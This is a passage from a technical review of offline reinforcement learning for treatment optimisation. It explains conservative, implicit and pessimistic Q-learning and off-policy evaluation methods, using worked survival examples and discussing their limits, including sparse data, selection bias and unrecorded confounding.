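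Fatemi and co-authors proposed looking for treatments to avoid. As Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, summarise it, their method identifies states from which a bad outcome is unavoidable, known as *medical dead-ends*. It learns a separate Q-function, $Q_D$, from a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, without discounting. The quantity $-Q_D(s,a)$ is then the risk of death after treatment $a$ even if every later decision is the best possible, and the policy may choose $a$ with probability at most

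$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

If a treatment leads to a dead-end (a state from which death can no longer be prevented) 80% of the time, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. This rule does not require ranking the acceptable treatments. Its main evidence is the deaths in the log, which a cloning algorithm cannot use to learn what to avoid. But the risk estimate, $Q_D$, also comes from the log, so it can be too low for a dangerous treatment with few records.

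### Lowering the estimates

Another group of methods leaves all actions available but makes the unsupported ones unattractive. *Conservative Q-learning*, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to the usual regression. In its common form, it minimises

$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_b(\cdot \mid s)}\, Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big]$$

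The last term fits the Q-function to the targets $y$, and $\alpha$ here sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is a smooth approximation of the highest Q-value in the state, so minimising it lowers the Q-values of the actions rated highest. The term after the minus sign offsets this for logged actions by raising their Q-values.

For example, suppose three doses have Q-values of 1, 2 and 4, and doctors gave the first two equally often but never gave the third. A small training step on the penalty alone raises the first two values and lowers the third, in the proportions 0.46 to 0.39 to 0.84. The regression term limits the shift for the first two doses. The log has no data on the third dose to counter the penalty, so its value keeps falling until it is no longer high relative to the others.

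Nambiar and colleagues compared conservative Q-learning with an ordinary off-policy method on treatment records for type 2 diabetes and sepsis. Conservative Q-learning's recommendations were closer to clinical practice and had better outcomes, as estimated from the records. The researchers also found that when doctors often choose a suboptimal treatment, because of time pressure or a patient's preference, the penalty favours that treatment because it is common. To correct this, they resample the records so that rarer actions appear more often, which weakens the penalty on them. This helps when a good treatment is uncommon but still has a fair number of records. If a treatment has only two records, copying them a hundred times adds no information about how other patients would fare, and for the severe patients it would remove much of the protection the penalty provides.

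*Implicit Q-learning* never asks for the value of an unlogged action during training. It learns a second function, $V(s)$, that estimates how good the better logged actions in a state are, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{Q(s,a) < V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)^2\Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.5$, errors in both directions count equally and $V(s)$ is the average Q-value of the logged actions. With $\tau = 0.9$, errors count nine times as much when $V(s)$ is below an action's Q-value as when it is above, which raises $V(s)$. If doctors gave 80% of patients a dose with a Q-value of 40 and the rest a dose with a Q-value of 60, $V$ is 44 at $\tau = 0.5$, about 54 at 0.9 and about 59 at 0.99. The Q-function then learns from the target $r + \gamma V(s')$, which contains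 no maximum over actions. To obtain a policy, the algorithm copies the logged actions, giving more weight to those whose Q-value exceeds $V$.

The state's value depends on how often each action appears in the data as well as on how good its outcomes are. If both untreated severe patients survive, their apparent value is 100 and that of the 398 treated patients is 70, yet with $\tau = 0.9$ the state's value is only about 71. Two lucky records can therefore distort the targets for earlier steps only slightly, but a genuinely better treatment with two records would also have little effect on them.

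### What pessimism guarantees and what it costs

Conservative Q-learning is one form of pessimism. The survey gives the general recipe, which is to subtract a penalty $\Gamma$ that is large where data are scarce, and to choose the action with the highest value of

$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = \hat{Q}(s,a) - \Gamma(s,a)$$

Suppose there is only one decision and the penalty is large enough that every estimate $\hat{Q}$ lies within $\Gamma$ of the true $Q$. If $\hat{a}$ is the action the learner chooses and $a$ is any other, then

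$$Q(s,\hat{a}) \;\ge\; \hat{Q}(s,\hat{a}) - \Gamma(s,\hat{a}) \;\ge\; \hat{Q}(s,a) - \Gamma(s,a) \;\ge\; Q(s,a) - 2\,\Gamma(s,a)$$

The first and last steps hold because the estimates are within $\Gamma$ of the truth, and the middle step holds because $\hat{a}$ has the highest penalised value. The learner loses at most $2\Gamma(s,a)$ compared with action $a$. This bound depends only on the uncertainty about $a$, however badly the log covers everything else.

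The same reasoning extends to sequences of decisions. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes pessimistic value iteration, an algorithm by Jin, Yang and Wang that subtracts the penalty at every step of the backward calculation. If the penalties are valid, the learned policy $\hat{\pi}$ satisfies

$$V^{\pi} - V^{\hat{\pi}} \le 2 \sum_{h} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

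for any comparison policy $\pi$. The average is over the states and actions that $\pi$ would visit at each step $h$. The loss is small against any policy the log covers well, and if the best policy is among them, the learner comes close to it. This is why single-policy concentrability can be enough.

In the log of 1,000 patients, 398 severe patients were treated and 2 were not. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an observed survival rate, gives a penalty of 7 percentage points for the treated group and 96 for the untreated group at 95% confidence. When both untreated patients survive, their penalised survival rate is 100 − 96 = 4%, compared with 70 − 7 = 63% for the treated patients, so the learner keeps treating severe patients.

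Among the mild patients, 95% survived with or without treatment. The penalty is about 6 points for the 540 untreated patients and 18 for the 60 treated, so the learner leaves mild patients untreated, as most doctors did. It would do the same if all 60 treated patients had survived, because treatment would score 100 − 18 = 82 and no treatment would score 95 − 6 = 89. A pessimistic learner would therefore reject a treatment that might be saving 5 in every 100 mild patients. It will depart from usual practice only where many doctors have already done so with clearly better results.

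Staying near past practice is also harder when there was more than one practice. Suppose half the doctors in a log treat low blood pressure with a lot of fluid and little vasopressor, and the other half do the opposite. A policy that must stay close to the average action gives moderate amounts of both, a combination none of the doctors used. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Constraint Conflict in Offline RL*, instead keep the policy close to a weighted median of the logged actions, with more weight on those near the policy's current choice. The policy can then settle on one of the practices. They tested this method only on simulated robots, where it had the highest average score in 5 of 9 tasks.

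Pessimism does not correct for confounding. The penalty depends on the number of records, and the calculation assumes that treated and untreated patients with the same recorded state are comparable. Suppose that, among patients with the same recorded state, 70% of 200 treated patients survived and 90% of 200 untreated patients did, because doctors withheld the drug from those who looked well at the bedside, which was not recorded. The penalty is about 10 points for both groups, so the learner recommends withholding the drug even if it helps everyone. With ten times as many records, the penalties shrink and the same wrong recommendation looks better supported. Matsson notes that no statistical test can verify that the recorded state includes every confounder.

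### Keeping patients in familiar states

Most of these methods check whether an action is common in the current state. As the previous section showed, a policy can take a common action at every step and still bring patients into states the log hardly contains. *Model-based* methods can address this because they learn to predict the next state, and so can follow where a policy leads. A widely used one, MOPO, trains the policy on simulated trajectories and lowers the reward where the model is uncertain:

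$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u$ measures the uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Tumay and colleagues, who studied how to wean patients off heart pumps, object that such measures mix uncertainty from having seen few similar cases with uncertainty from real variation among patients in the same state, and that only the first is a reason to avoid an action. They therefore set $u(s,a) = \tau - \log p(s,a)$, where $p$ is the estimated density of logged data around that state and action, and $\tau$ is now a density threshold. Where the logged data are dense, $u$ is negative and the reward gets a small bonus.

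Adding random noise to 80% of the transitions in a simulated log reduced the reward of MOPO's policy by 10.6% and that of the proposed method's policy by 0.1%, which supports the objection. When trained on the records of 379 patients, the proposed method's policy scored 0.69 for blood pressure, heart rate and pulse strength, compared with 0.56 for the doctors' own pump settings and 0.37 for MOPO. Behaviour cloning did better than the proposed method on a separate score for lowering support while the patient was stable (0.35 against 0.17).

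All these scores, including the doctors', come from six-hour simulations in a "digital twin", a network trained on the same records. Because those records contain few unstable patients at low pump levels, the simulations provide little evidence about the danger of lowering support too soon.

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, use a constraint instead of a penalty. They train a classifier, the "guardian", to recognise combinations of state and action that lie outside the logged data. The learning problem is then

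$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi}_{r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}_{g} \le \bar{c}_{g}, \quad V^{\pi}_{c_j} \le \bar{c}_j \ \text{for each } j$$

where $V^{\pi}_{g}$ is the expected discounted number of steps outside the data and each $V^{\pi}_{c_j}$ adds up violations of a medical limit. In their sepsis study, the limits were an oxygen saturation of at least 92% and a minimum output of urine. They prove that, with enough data, a policy meeting the first constraint probably stays within the logged region for a given number of steps. The proof concerns a polynomial classifier, whereas the experiments used a simpler approximation.

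On 18,923 intensive care stays, the model-based policy's choices almost never matched the clinicians' without the guardian, but matched them 55% of the time with it. Yan and colleagues also report an estimated mortality of 1.4%, compared with 6.3% for standard care, but no patient received this treatment. The 6.3% baseline is also puzzling because 21% of the patients died in the sepsis records that Gottesman and colleagues used, so it is hard to read these figures as ordinary death rates. With conservative Q-learning, the guardian raised agreement with clinicians from 79% to 91%, but estimated mortality also rose, from 4.9% to 5.5%.

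Distance can also measure how well the data cover an action, as density does. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (Wanjari, 2026) adds "geometric pessimism" to implicit Q-learning. For every logged step, the method computes the average distance to the 10 most similar combinations of state and action, and lowers the reward if that distance is large. Because the log doesn't change, the method does this only once, before training. Implicit Q-learning already ignores unlogged actions, so the penalty applies to isolated records, such as the two untreated severe patients.

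On a simulated hopping robot, the penalty raised the average score from 80 to 99, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. It also made repeated runs much more consistent. It made no clear difference on two other robots. On sepsis records, Wanjari reports that the learned policy improved on the clinicians' choices, whereas ordinary implicit Q-learning did not. But this improvement was measured with the algorithm's own Q-function, which is what extrapolation error distorts. The new policy also agreed more often with the clinicians' last decisions in a stay (86% against 75%). That measure includes patients who died as well as those who recovered, so it doesn't show that the decisions were good.

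Researchers can run a policy freely only on simulated patients. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) simulates patients with sepsis and acute low blood pressure, partly so that others can compare ordinary, conservative and guarded Q-learning under equal conditions. Each simulated patient combines simplified equations of physiology with a network trained on one patient's record. An algorithm that fails on these simulated patients is unlikely to be worth testing on real ones. Success is weaker evidence, because the simulator extrapolates the response to doses the real patient never received.

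## How can a policy be valued before anyone follows it?

Off-policy evaluation estimates a target policy's value from a log in two main ways. Some estimators reweight the logged outcomes so that the log resembles one the target policy would have produced. Others use the log to predict outcomes under the target policy and average the predictions. Uehara, Shi and Kallus (2025) survey the field in *A review of off-policy evaluation in reinforcement learning*.

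### Reweighting the logged outcomes

*Importance sampling* multiplies each outcome by an importance weight, which is the probability of the logged action under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. For $n$ patients with one decision each, the estimate is

$$\hat{V}_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\, r_i, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_b(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

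Importance sampling estimates a target policy's value by reweighting logged outcomes. If doctors chose an action half as often as the target policy would, each patient who received it counts twice. The estimate is right on average if doctors had some chance of choosing any action the target policy might choose for a similar patient, the probabilities used for the doctors' choices are correct, and the record includes every confounder. The method doesn't need a model of how patients respond to treatment.

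The log of 1,000 patients, in which doctors left only 2 of 400 severe patients untreated, can be used to value the policy "treat nobody". Treated patients get a weight of 0. Doctors left 90% of mild patients untreated, so each of those 540 patients gets a weight of 1/0.9, or 1.11. They left 0.5% of severe patients untreated, so each of those two gets a weight of 1/0.005, or 200. If $k$ of the two survive, the estimated survival rate is

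$$\hat{V}_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1.11 \times 513 + 200\,k}{1000} = 0.57 + 0.2\,k$$

because 513 of the 540 untreated mild patients survived. The estimate is 0.57 if neither severe patient survives, 0.77 if one does and 0.97 if both do. The true value is 0.73. The clinicians' own policy needs no weights, and its value is simply the survival rate in the log, about 0.85. Two patients therefore decide whether "treat nobody" looks much worse than current practice or much better.

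The *effective sample size* gives warning of this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of patients if all weights are the same and falls towards 1 as one patient's weight dominates. Here 542 patients match the policy, but the effective sample size is $1000^2/(667 + 80{,}000)$, or about 12. A common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10% of the sample, which would be 100.

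*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i\, r_i}{\sum_i \rho_i}$$

In this log the weights add up to 1,000, so the two estimators give the same result. They differ when chance makes an action more or less common in the log than its probability implies. Suppose doctors leave a severe patient untreated with a known probability of 0.5%, but in another log three went untreated and all survived. Ordinary importance sampling then gives a survival rate of 117%. The weighted form gives 97.5%, and it always stays within the range of the observed outcomes. It is slightly biased, but the bias disappears as the log grows. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, preferred it because it tends to be more stable.

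Analysts often cap large weights, which is called clipping. With a cap of 10, the weighted estimate for "treat nobody" is 0.92, 0.94 or 0.95, depending on how many of the two patients survive. The estimate now exceeds the clinicians' 0.85 in every case because clipping has removed most of the severe patients' share of the total. The effective sample size rises to about 440 because clipping reduces the large random error, but it doesn't measure the large systematic error that clipping introduces.

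### Weights over many decisions

For a sequence of decisions, the weight of a trajectory is the product of the ratios at its steps:

$$\rho_{0:t} = \prod_{j=0}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_j \mid s_j)}{\pi_b(a_j \mid s_j)}$$

Importance sampling multiplies each trajectory's total reward by a weight, $\rho_{0:H}$, which is the trajectory's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data. The probabilities of how patients respond are the same under both policies, so they cancel, leaving a product of one ratio per step. These products become extremely uneven across trajectories as stays get longer, which is the curse of horizon.

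The *per-decision* form reduces the problem when rewards arrive along the way. A reward at step $t$ cannot depend on actions taken later, so it needs only the ratios up to that step:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{PDIS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\rho^{(i)}_{0:t}\,r^{(i)}_{t}$$

Dividing each step's weights by their average at that step gives the weighted version. In the earlier coin-flip example, where the target policy always takes the first of two actions, the per-decision form reduces the largest weight on the first reward from 262,144 to 2, but the largest weight on the eighteenth is still 262,144. The per-decision form doesn't help with the sepsis records, because their only reward comes at the last step.

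Policies that always pick a single action are also hard to evaluate, because one mismatch with the logged actions sets a whole trajectory's weight to zero. Researchers therefore often "soften" such a policy. Tang and Wiens gave the chosen action a probability of 99% and divided the remaining 1% among the others. More trajectories then have a nonzero weight, but the estimate is for the softened policy, not the original. *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management*, a study of low blood pressure during surgery, used a logarithm and a softmax function to limit the range of the cumulative weights. This steadies the estimate but changes the proportions between the weights, which must be exact for importance sampling to be valid.

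Weights can become unusable even with very few decisions. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used the records of 44,894 Korean patients to study drugs that prevent clots after a stroke. Each patient had two decision points, in the acute phase and at discharge. The effective sample size for a learned policy was 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the sample, and the largest weight was $9.8 \times 10^{14}$. A weight that large means the model of the doctors' behaviour assigned a probability of less than one in 900 trillion to a pair of treatments that a patient actually received, a figure that no data set of this size can support.

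*Marginalised importance weighting* avoids products over time by weighting single steps. It uses the density ratio from the discussion of coverage, $w(s,a) = d^{\pi}(s,a)/d^{D}(s,a)$, and averages over all $N$ logged steps:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{MIW}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat{w}(s_j,a_j)\,r_j$$

In the coin-flip example, every first action gets a weight of 2, at whatever step it occurs. Another advantage is that one set of weights can value a policy under several definitions of success, because the ratio depends on the policy and on how patients respond, but not on the reward (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026, *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning*).

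The difficulty is that nobody observes the density ratio. Researchers estimate it from a balance condition that must hold for every function $g$ of state and action:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[w(s,a)\,\{g(s,a) - \gamma\, g(s',a')\}\big] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(s_0,a_0)\big]$$

Here the target policy chooses $a'$ and $a_0$. If $g$ is 1 for one combination of state and action and 0 for all others, the condition requires the share of steps the target policy spends in that combination to equal the share that start there plus the discounted share that arrive from elsewhere. Many methods choose weights that keep the largest violation small across a chosen set of functions, so they can miss an imbalance that none of those functions detects. Van der Laan and Kallus add that tuning is hard because held-out data do not come with the correct weights, unlike held-out photographs, which can be labelled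 with the correct diagnosis. They propose a correction that rescales a fitted set of weights to restore balance while keeping their order. Where overlap is poor, the true ratio is itself large. For the untreated severe patients it is 200, as in ordinary importance sampling.

### Where the behaviour probabilities come from

Some tutoring software stores the behaviour probabilities, but with clinical logs, researchers have to estimate them from the doctors' choices. If there are only a few states, they divide the number of times doctors took an action in a state by the number of times the state occurred. If the states are continuous measurements, they train a classifier to predict the action.

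Small errors in estimated probabilities matter when the probabilities are small. Suppose a classifier estimates the chance that a severe patient goes untreated as 1% instead of 0.5%. The weight falls from 200 to 100, and the importance-sampling estimate for "treat nobody" averages 0.65 over many logs instead of 0.73. If the classifier estimates 0.25%, the average rises to 0.89, which is above the clinicians' value. Ordinary tests of the classifier's accuracy would hardly distinguish the three probabilities. Errors also multiply over a stay. If each ratio is 10% too high, the weight after 13 steps is about 3.5 times too large.

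*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, a study of patients with sudden breathlessness, estimated the doctors' policy from one set of patients, used it to predict mortality in a held-out set, and compared the prediction with actual mortality. This check is useful because a large difference would mean that the doctors had changed their practice or that the states failed to capture how they decided. A close match is weaker evidence that the estimated policy is accurate, since overall mortality depends mostly on common choices and the large weights come from rare ones.

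Estimated probabilities also have an advantage over known ones, because they correct for a chance excess of untreated patients. In the log where three severe patients went untreated, the estimated probability is 3/400, so each of the three has a weight of 133 and the estimate is 97%, rather than the 117% that the known probability gives.

Simplifying a data set before publishing it can make it impossible to evaluate a policy. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, give the example of Yahoo news recommendation data, in which 1,193 user characteristics were reduced to six numbers. For settings with one decision per person, they ask when a policy's value can still be determined from a release that merges people who differed in the original data. The condition is that, for each action, people who can no longer be told apart must have the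 same importance weight.

If the hospital published its 1,000 records without the severity column, an analyst could not correctly value "treat nobody", even though following that policy requires no knowledge of severity. Untreated mild patients need a weight of 1.11 and untreated severe patients need 200, but the analyst could not tell them apart. The analyst would see 542 similar untreated patients and estimate their survival at 95%, and a million more records without severity would not correct the figure. The records would still give the value of the clinicians' own policy, because every patient's weight is then 1.

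A data release therefore has to preserve the distinctions that matter for the policies people will want to value. Lee and colleagues also show how to repair a release by adding a label with a limited number of categories. In 24 tasks built from KuaiRec, a video recommendation data set, labels with up to 64 categories narrowed the range of values compatible with the data by a median of 93%. Whoever prepares the release must know which policies or comparisons it should support, because a label that is enough for one policy may not be enough for another.

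### Predicting outcomes instead

*Fitted Q-evaluation* learns the Q-function of the target policy by repeated regression. Starting from $\hat{Q}_0 = 0$, each round solves

$$\hat{Q}_{m+1} = \arg\min_{f}\sum_{(s,a,r,s') \in \mathcal{D}}\Big(f(s,a) - r - \gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a' \mid s')\,\hat{Q}_m(s',a')\Big)^2$$

and after the last round the estimate is the average over the patients' initial states:

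$$\hat{V}_{\text{FQE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{a}\pi(a \mid s^{(i)}_0)\,\hat{Q}(s^{(i)}_0,a)$$

The first round of regression predicts the immediate reward, the second predicts the rewards over two steps, and so on. The method resembles fitted Q-iteration, except that it averages over the target policy's next actions instead of taking the maximum. It needs a state with the Markov property, enough coverage, and a type of model that can represent the Q-function, but it doesn't need behaviour probabilities or products of weights.

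With one decision per patient, fitted Q-evaluation is a single regression. If the regression takes the average outcome in each group, it predicts that 95% of untreated mild patients survive and that 0%, 50% or 100% of untreated severe patients do. The corresponding estimates for "treat nobody" are again 0.57, 0.77 and 0.97.

A simpler regression, which assumes that treatment adds the same amount to every patient's chance of survival, gives a steadier but more misleading answer. Because only two severe patients went untreated, the estimated effect comes largely from the mild patients, who show no effect of treatment. The regression therefore predicts that roughly 70% of severe patients would survive without treatment. It values "treat nobody" at between 0.84 and 0.86 whatever happened to the two untreated severe patients, so withholding treatment appears to make no difference. Nothing in the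 estimate shows that the figure for severe patients came largely from mild ones.

*Model-based* evaluation learns how patients respond and then simulates the target policy. It estimates the next-state probabilities $\hat{P}$ and the rewards $\hat{r}$ from the log, starts from the logged initial states, and averages the simulated totals:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{MB}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\hat{P},\,\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\,\hat{r}(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0 = s^{(i)}_0\right]$$

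Tumay and colleagues, for example, scored policies for heart pumps with a digital twin. Clinicians can check whether the simulated patients behave plausibly, which is harder to do with a Q-function. But errors compound because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. If a model has an independent 5% chance of making a serious error at each step, about half of its 13-step simulations will contain at least one. Evaluators must also choose how long each simulation runs, and a length typical of past hospital stays may be wrong for a policy that gets patients home earlier.

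### Combining predictions with weights

*Doubly robust* estimation starts from a prediction and uses the weights to correct it:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat{V}(s_0) + \sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^{t}\rho_{0:t}\Big(r_t + \gamma\hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \hat{Q}(s_t,a_t)\Big)\right]^{(i)}$$

$\hat{V}(s)$ is the average of $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ over the target policy's actions and is zero after the last step. The term in round brackets is the difference between what happened at a step and what the Q-function predicted. If the Q-function is right, these differences average out to zero, so errors in the weights matter little. If the Q-function is wrong but the behaviour probabilities are right, the weighted differences remove the error on average. The estimate therefore approaches the true value if either the Q-function or the behaviour probabilities are right. Van der Laan and Kallus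 note that marginalised weights can replace the products, and that the resulting estimate can be as precise as the data allow.

The correction brings back the noise of the weights. In the log of 1,000 patients, it changes the simple regression's estimate for "treat nobody" from about 0.85 to 0.57, 0.77 or 0.97, depending on the outcomes of the two untreated severe patients. The same three estimates are possible even if someone supplies the correct figure of 40% for untreated severe patients. That prediction alone would give exactly 0.73, but the correction multiplies the two patients' deviations from 40% by 200 each.

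Importance sampling, its weighted form, regression on group averages and doubly robust estimation give exactly the same estimate in this log because they rely on the same two patients, and that estimate can be 24 percentage points too high. If both patients survived, error bars from resampling the log don't reveal the problem either, because every resampled log contains only survivors among the untreated severe patients. Agreement among several estimators therefore adds little support to a paper's result unless the estimators rely on different evidence.

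Disagreement between estimates is more informative than agreement. In the stroke study, a doubly robust estimate with weights capped at 10 differed from the fitted Q-evaluation estimate by 0.055 under the standard reward. That difference was about eight times the estimated improvement over the doctors, 0.0069, so at least one of the estimates was too inaccurate to detect an improvement of that size.

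### Choosing among candidate policies

Learning algorithms have many settings, such as the size of a neural network and the number of training rounds, and each combination produces a different policy. In supervised learning, researchers compare models by their accuracy on held-out data. In 2021, Tang and Wiens proposed comparing policies on held-out data too, using off-policy evaluation instead of accuracy.

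Tang and Wiens tested the estimators on a sepsis simulator with 1,440 states and eight combinations of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. The reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death. They simulated 10,000 patients for training and another 10,000 for validation, all treated at random, and trained 96 policies with different settings. They then used each estimator to rank the policies on the validation patients. Because they knew the simulator's rules, they could calculate each policy's true value and compare the estimated ranking with the true one. They measured the match by rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means one no better than chance. They repeated the experiment ten times.

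| Method of ranking | Needs behaviour probabilities? | Needs a new model for each policy? | Average rank correlation with true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | No | Yes | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | Yes | No | 0.74 |
| Model-based simulation | No | No, only new simulations | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust, with fitted Q-evaluation | Yes | Yes | 0.64 |
| Q-values from the learning algorithm itself | No | No | Below 0.3 |

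An estimator can rank policies well even if its values are wrong. The learned model gave nearly every policy a value close to zero and still ordered them fairly well. Weighted importance sampling produced values across almost the whole range from −1 to +1 but still separated good policies from bad ones. The doubly robust estimator ranked the policies less well than either of its two components, and its top-ranked policy was sometimes more than 0.5 worse than the best candidate. With every estimator, however, the top five nearly always included a policy about as good as the best.

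Fitted Q-evaluation has to repeat its regressions for each candidate policy, so Tang and Wiens suggested first using weighted importance sampling to select the most promising policies, then ranking only those with fitted Q-evaluation. With 24 of the 96 policies kept, this two-step method selected policies at least as well as fitted Q-evaluation alone and took much less computation. It did less well with only 500 validation patients, when the importance weights were too noisy for the first selection.

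These correlations come from favourable conditions. Treatments were random, so every action had a probability of one in eight in every state, which is not true of any hospital log. The simulated records also had no missing measurements and at most 20 steps. When the validation data came from a nearly optimal policy that rarely tried other actions, the policies selected were slightly worse. Ranking policies by the learning algorithm's own Q-values failed even under these conditions, which is good evidence against doing so. The experiment is weaker evidence that fitted Q-evaluation will rank policies well on clinical records.

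On the stroke records, Rhee found that values read directly from the learned Q-function were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation, over about 450 training runs. The learned Q-function still contains the overestimates that made the policy look good, whereas fitted Q-evaluation takes the policy as given and fits a new Q-function to it, without maximizing over actions.

The factor of 131 should not be assumed to hold in other studies. Rhee notes that it depends on the data and the algorithm, and the improvements estimated by fitted Q-evaluation were so close to zero that small changes in them would greatly alter the ratio. Rhee calls fitted Q-evaluation the least problematic method for these data but acknowledges that its model may not be able to represent the real Q-function, so its estimates cannot be treated as the true values when judging the other method.

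### Why the best of many estimates is too high

An estimator that is right on average for each policy still tends to overestimate the policy with the highest estimate. Suppose 96 policies would all lead to 85% survival, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The highest of the 96 errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations, or 5 percentage points, so the policy with the highest estimate appears to achieve about 90% survival. Estimates for policies learned from the same records tend to have similar errors, which reduces this inflation but doesn't eliminate it.

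The naive learner trained on the log of 1,000 patients is an extreme case. It selects the policy of withholding treatment from severe patients only when both untreated severe patients in the log survived, so its estimate for that policy is always 24 points too high when it selects it.

Researchers can keep the choice of a policy separate from the estimate of its value by splitting the patients into three groups. They learn candidate policies from the first group, choose among them with the second, and value the chosen policy with the third. Luck that influenced the choice then has no effect on the final estimate. All steps of a patient's stay must go into the same group, or information about the outcome leaks between groups. The third group should be used only once. If researchers revise the policy after seeing the result and test it on the same patients again, those patients have influenced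 the choice of policy.

Learning from one half of the log and evaluating on the other removes the inflation but adds no information. Suppose each half contains one untreated severe patient. If the patient in the first half survives, the learner chooses to withhold treatment, and the second half then values that policy at 0.57 or 0.97, depending on whether the other patient survives. The estimate averages 0.73, so it is no longer inflated, but neither figure is useful to a hospital. The learner also makes the wrong choice more often, because one chance survival is now enough to cause it. That happens in 40% of cases, compared with 16% when both patients had to survive. In about half of all random splits, both untreated patients fall into the same half, and the other half contains no evidence about the policy for severe patients.

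Researchers often compromise by reusing data. Tang and Wiens used the same validation patients to fit the models their estimators needed and to calculate the estimates. This made better use of the data but may break the independence that the theory assumes. Rhee used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the patients serves in turn as the test group, and repeated it with three random seeds. The 15 estimates are not independent, because their training groups overlap.

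The number of candidates includes every variation the researchers tried, not only the policies in the final comparison. Rhee tested 14 definitions of the reward. Under the standard definition, the learned policy seemed better than the doctors' with a p-value of 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Correcting for 14 attempts lowers the threshold to 0.0036, so the result is no longer significant. The result under another definition met the stricter threshold, but Rhee attributes the apparent benefit to confounding.

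A separate database offers a stronger test than a random split because its patients and doctors differ from those in the training data. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* split its main database 80/20 into training and validation sets, then applied fitted Q-evaluation to a second intensive-care database. A policy that fits the quirks of one database should lose its advantage in another. But if doctors in both databases withheld steroids for the same unrecorded reasons, both evaluations would contain the same error.

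## What if the record omits the reasons for past decisions?

When a doctor's reason for choosing a treatment also affects how the patient fares, epidemiologists call this *confounding by indication*. If the record omits the reason, estimates from the log can be wrong even if it contains thousands of examples of every action.

### A helpful drug that looks harmful

In a hypothetical log of 1,000 patients, half looked well at the bedside and half looked ill, but nobody recorded which. Doctors gave a drug to 20% of those who looked well and 80% of those who looked ill. The drug improves survival in both groups.

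| | Treated | Survived | Untreated | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked well (not recorded) | 100 | 95 (95%) | 400 | 360 (90%) |
| Looked ill (not recorded) | 400 | 240 (60%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All patients (recorded) | 500 | 335 (67%) | 500 | 410 (82%) |

A researcher who has only the bottom row will conclude that the drug causes 15 extra deaths per 100 patients. In fact, 77.5% of patients would survive if doctors treated everyone and 70% if they treated nobody. Coverage checks would not reveal the error, because half the patients received the drug and half did not. Importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation and doubly robust estimation would all put survival at 67% if doctors treated everyone and 82% if they treated nobody.

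In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) note that clinicians use what they see and what patients tell them, but little of this reaches the electronic record. For example, undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and the first antibiotic, while also complicating the illness. Liao and colleagues mention patients who move to comfort care. A policy learned without adjusting for that decision may reproduce the withdrawal of treatment and give unsafe recommendations.

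### The assumption that nobody can check

To value a policy from a log, the usual methods assume *sequential exchangeability*, which Namkoong and colleagues call sequential ignorability. Let $R_t(a_{1:t})$ be the reward a patient would get at step $t$ after the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$, whatever the doctors actually did, and define $S_t(a_{1:t-1})$ likewise for states. With $H_t$ as the recorded history, the assumption is

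$$A_t \;\perp\; \big\{R_t(a_{1:t}),\, S_{t+1}(a_{1:t}),\, \dots,\, R_T(a_{1:T})\big\} \;\Big|\; H_t$$

for every step and every sequence of actions. In words, among patients with the same recorded history, the doctor's choice carries no further information about how each patient would respond to any treatment.

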